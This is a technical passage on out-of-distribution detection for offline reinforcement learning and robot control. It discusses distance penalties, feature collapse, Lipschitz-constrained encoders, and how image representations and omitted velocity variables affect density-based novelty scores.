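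Shrestha and colleagues tested the penalty on Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, using the true four-number state and three datasets of 100,000 steps. Without a penalty, the policy performed extremely poorly on every dataset. With a very large penalty, the policy copied whatever the data contained, so it did well only if the data came from a well-trained policy. Between these extremes, the exact size of the penalty mattered little.

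Their performance guarantee shows what makes a good representation. Apart from a term for random variation, the policy's value is at most

2 · L · d̄ / (1 − γ)

below the best possible value. Here d̄ is the largest average distance from any state-action pair to its k nearest records, and L is the most that values can change per unit of distance. Multiplying all features by ten makes d̄ ten times as large and L a tenth as large, so the product stays the same if C also falls to a tenth. A better representation has to make values change more slowly relative to the spacing of the data. For L = 2, d̄ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 40. In an unbounded state space d̄ is infinite, since some states are arbitrarily far from the data, and the guarantee is empty.

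For image input, Shrestha and colleagues take features from a network with random weights, a Q-network trained on the dataset, or a network trained to imitate the behavior policy. They prefer Q-network features on theoretical grounds, because the last layer computes Q as a weighted sum of the features, so states with similar features must have similar predicted values. But those predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar states. If the network gives an unfamiliar state the same features as a familiar one, both get the same predicted values and the distance between them is zero.

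### Feature collapse

This failure is called feature collapse. Suppose a controller balances a pole using only the sum of its tilt and its rate of turn, in suitable units. A network trained to copy the controller needs to keep only that sum. If it keeps nothing else, a pole with a tilt of 2 and a rate of −2 has the same feature, 0, as a pole that is upright and still. Any density or distance computed from the feature gives both states the same score, and more data from the same controller would not separate them.

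A network can perform well on familiar data even if its features have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks that separate two crescent-shaped classes of points equally well, but one gives the two classes strongly correlated features, which could make its uncertainty estimates unreliable. Test accuracy alone could not reveal this problem, just as an agent's normal returns would not show whether its encoder discards information that matters only in unfamiliar states.

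A common remedy limits how much the encoder f may shrink or stretch distances:

K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The lower limit K_L prevents collapse, and the upper limit K_U keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, a query 3 units from its nearest stored input is at least 1.5 units from every stored feature vector. A query 0.5 units from its nearest stored input is at most 1 unit from the nearest stored feature vector. The encoder can therefore reverse the order of two nearest-neighbor distances only if they differ by less than a factor of four.

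Networks can approximate these limits with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. If the added part changes by at most half as much as the input, each layer multiplies distances by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten layers the factor could be anywhere between 0.001 and 58. An upper limit alone may even do harm because a small one concentrates the features around their mean, as *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* points out.

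Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, 2021) trained image classifiers with both techniques, then fitted one Gaussian per class to the features. The table gives AUROCs for their method, DDU, after training on CIFAR-10. Entropy here measures how evenly a classifier spreads probability across the classes.

| Unfamiliar images | Entropy, one ordinary network | Feature density (DDU) | Entropy, five networks |
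|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |

DDU did about as well as five networks with a fraction of the computation. The table does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because DDU differs from the ordinary network in both its training and its score. In another experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues computed the feature densities of handwritten digits (familiar) and clothing (unfamiliar). The densities overlapped in two networks without the constraint and were separate in a constrained residual network, but these networks also differ in architecture.

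*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) examines the constraints more directly. The constraints reduced collapse, mostly through the residual connections, and could improve detection on simple tasks, but they did not improve it significantly on more complex ones. So preventing collapse is not enough for good detection, at least for image classifiers. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not prevent some features from collapsing completely.

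This may be partly because the constraint preserves a distance that was already poor. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the designer has to choose the input distance in advance, which is difficult for high-dimensional data, and that spectral normalization corresponds to Euclidean distance. In the earlier example with 49 irrelevant coordinates, an encoder that satisfied the lower limit could shrink those coordinates but not remove them. An encoder with fewer outputs than inputs cannot satisfy the limit everywhere, because any continuous map into fewer dimensions gives some distinct points the same output. Any compact representation loses some information, so the designer has to decide which differences it may lose.

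### Camera images

Pixels keep all the visual information, but the distance between two images is a poor measure of how similar the states are. In an 84 × 84 grayscale image with brightness between 0 and 1, brightening the room by 0.05 gives a squared distance of about 18 from the original, while removing a 10 × 10 object with a contrast of 0.4 gives only 16. Moving the object by 10 pixels or by 50 gives 32 either way, because the old and new positions don't overlap. Pixel distance therefore cannot guide a robot back toward a recorded position from farther away than the object's width.

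A random projection has the same faults because it roughly preserves distances. With Gaussian weights and 128 outputs, it typically preserves squared distances to within about 12%. Mittag and colleagues used a random projection to 128 numbers in their Breakout tests, so their results reflect the limits of this representation as well as those of the detectors.

Encoders trained for the task can correct both problems, but they discard information that training didn't require. Reichlin and colleagues trained an encoder to track the gripper's position, moving the object during training so that the encoder would ignore it. They note that the encoder can be used for other tasks as long as the rest of the scene stays the same. If someone puts a box in the gripper's path, the density will still be normal as long as the encoder tracks the gripper correctly.

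General pretrained features come from a network trained on a large, varied collection of images, so they may represent the box even if the robot's data contained no boxes. The best evidence for them comes from photographs, where a pretrained classifier's features greatly improved Kirichenko and colleagues' detection results. But classifiers learn to recognize a cup wherever it stands, so their features may change little when the cup moves 5 centimeters. The features would then hide a displacement that can make a grasp fail.

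Recent work on robots does not settle which state representation to use. FIDeL, from 2026, also relies on a vision-language model, so its overall performance does not show how good its image encodings are alone. Reichlin and colleagues used a pretrained network in their policy but not in their density estimate. A direct comparison would vary only the features, with the policy, score and false-alarm rate fixed, and would test displaced objects, new objects and harmless lighting changes separately. Pixels would probably do worst on lighting changes, and a gripper-position encoder on new objects.

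### Variables missing from the state

An unfamiliar state can look familiar if its representation leaves out velocity. Suppose a gripper in the dataset always passes the 0.30-meter position moving forward, at an average of 0.2 meters per second with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the gripper is now at the same position but moving backward at 0.2 meters per second, its velocity is 20 standard deviations from the recorded average. A density estimated over positions alone still gives this state the same score as a normal one.

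The reason is that a density over part of the state adds up all possible values of the rest:

p(x) = ∫ p(x, v) dv.

A high p(x) means that the position is common in the data, but possibly only at velocities other than the current one. Leaving out a coordinate can reduce nearest-neighbor distances but never increase them, because it removes a nonnegative term from every squared distance.

Adding the previous reading restores the velocity, but the distance between states still depends on the choice of coordinates. With readings every 0.1 seconds, the gripper's last two positions are (0.28, 0.30) when it moves forward and (0.32, 0.30) when it moves backward. These pairs are only 0.04 apart, less than the width of many reasonable kernels. Listing position and velocity instead gives the same information but puts the two cases 0.4 apart, ten times as far. It also magnifies sensor noise, so an error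 of 0.005 meters in each position reading produces an error of about 0.07 meters per second in the velocity.

Recovering other missing variables requires a longer memory. The density model of Reichlin and colleagues gets the object's location only from the first camera image of the trial. If someone moves the object halfway through, the model still assigns higher density to positions suited to the old location, and following that density would lead the gripper to the wrong place. A separate estimate of the object's position, updated at every step, would avoid this without giving the model images of the gripper.

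Some variables don't appear in any image. A robot arm carrying a heavier load than usual can have the same posture and velocity as an arm in the data. As with other changes in dynamics, a detector can pick up the extra load early only if it compares commands with the movements that follow.
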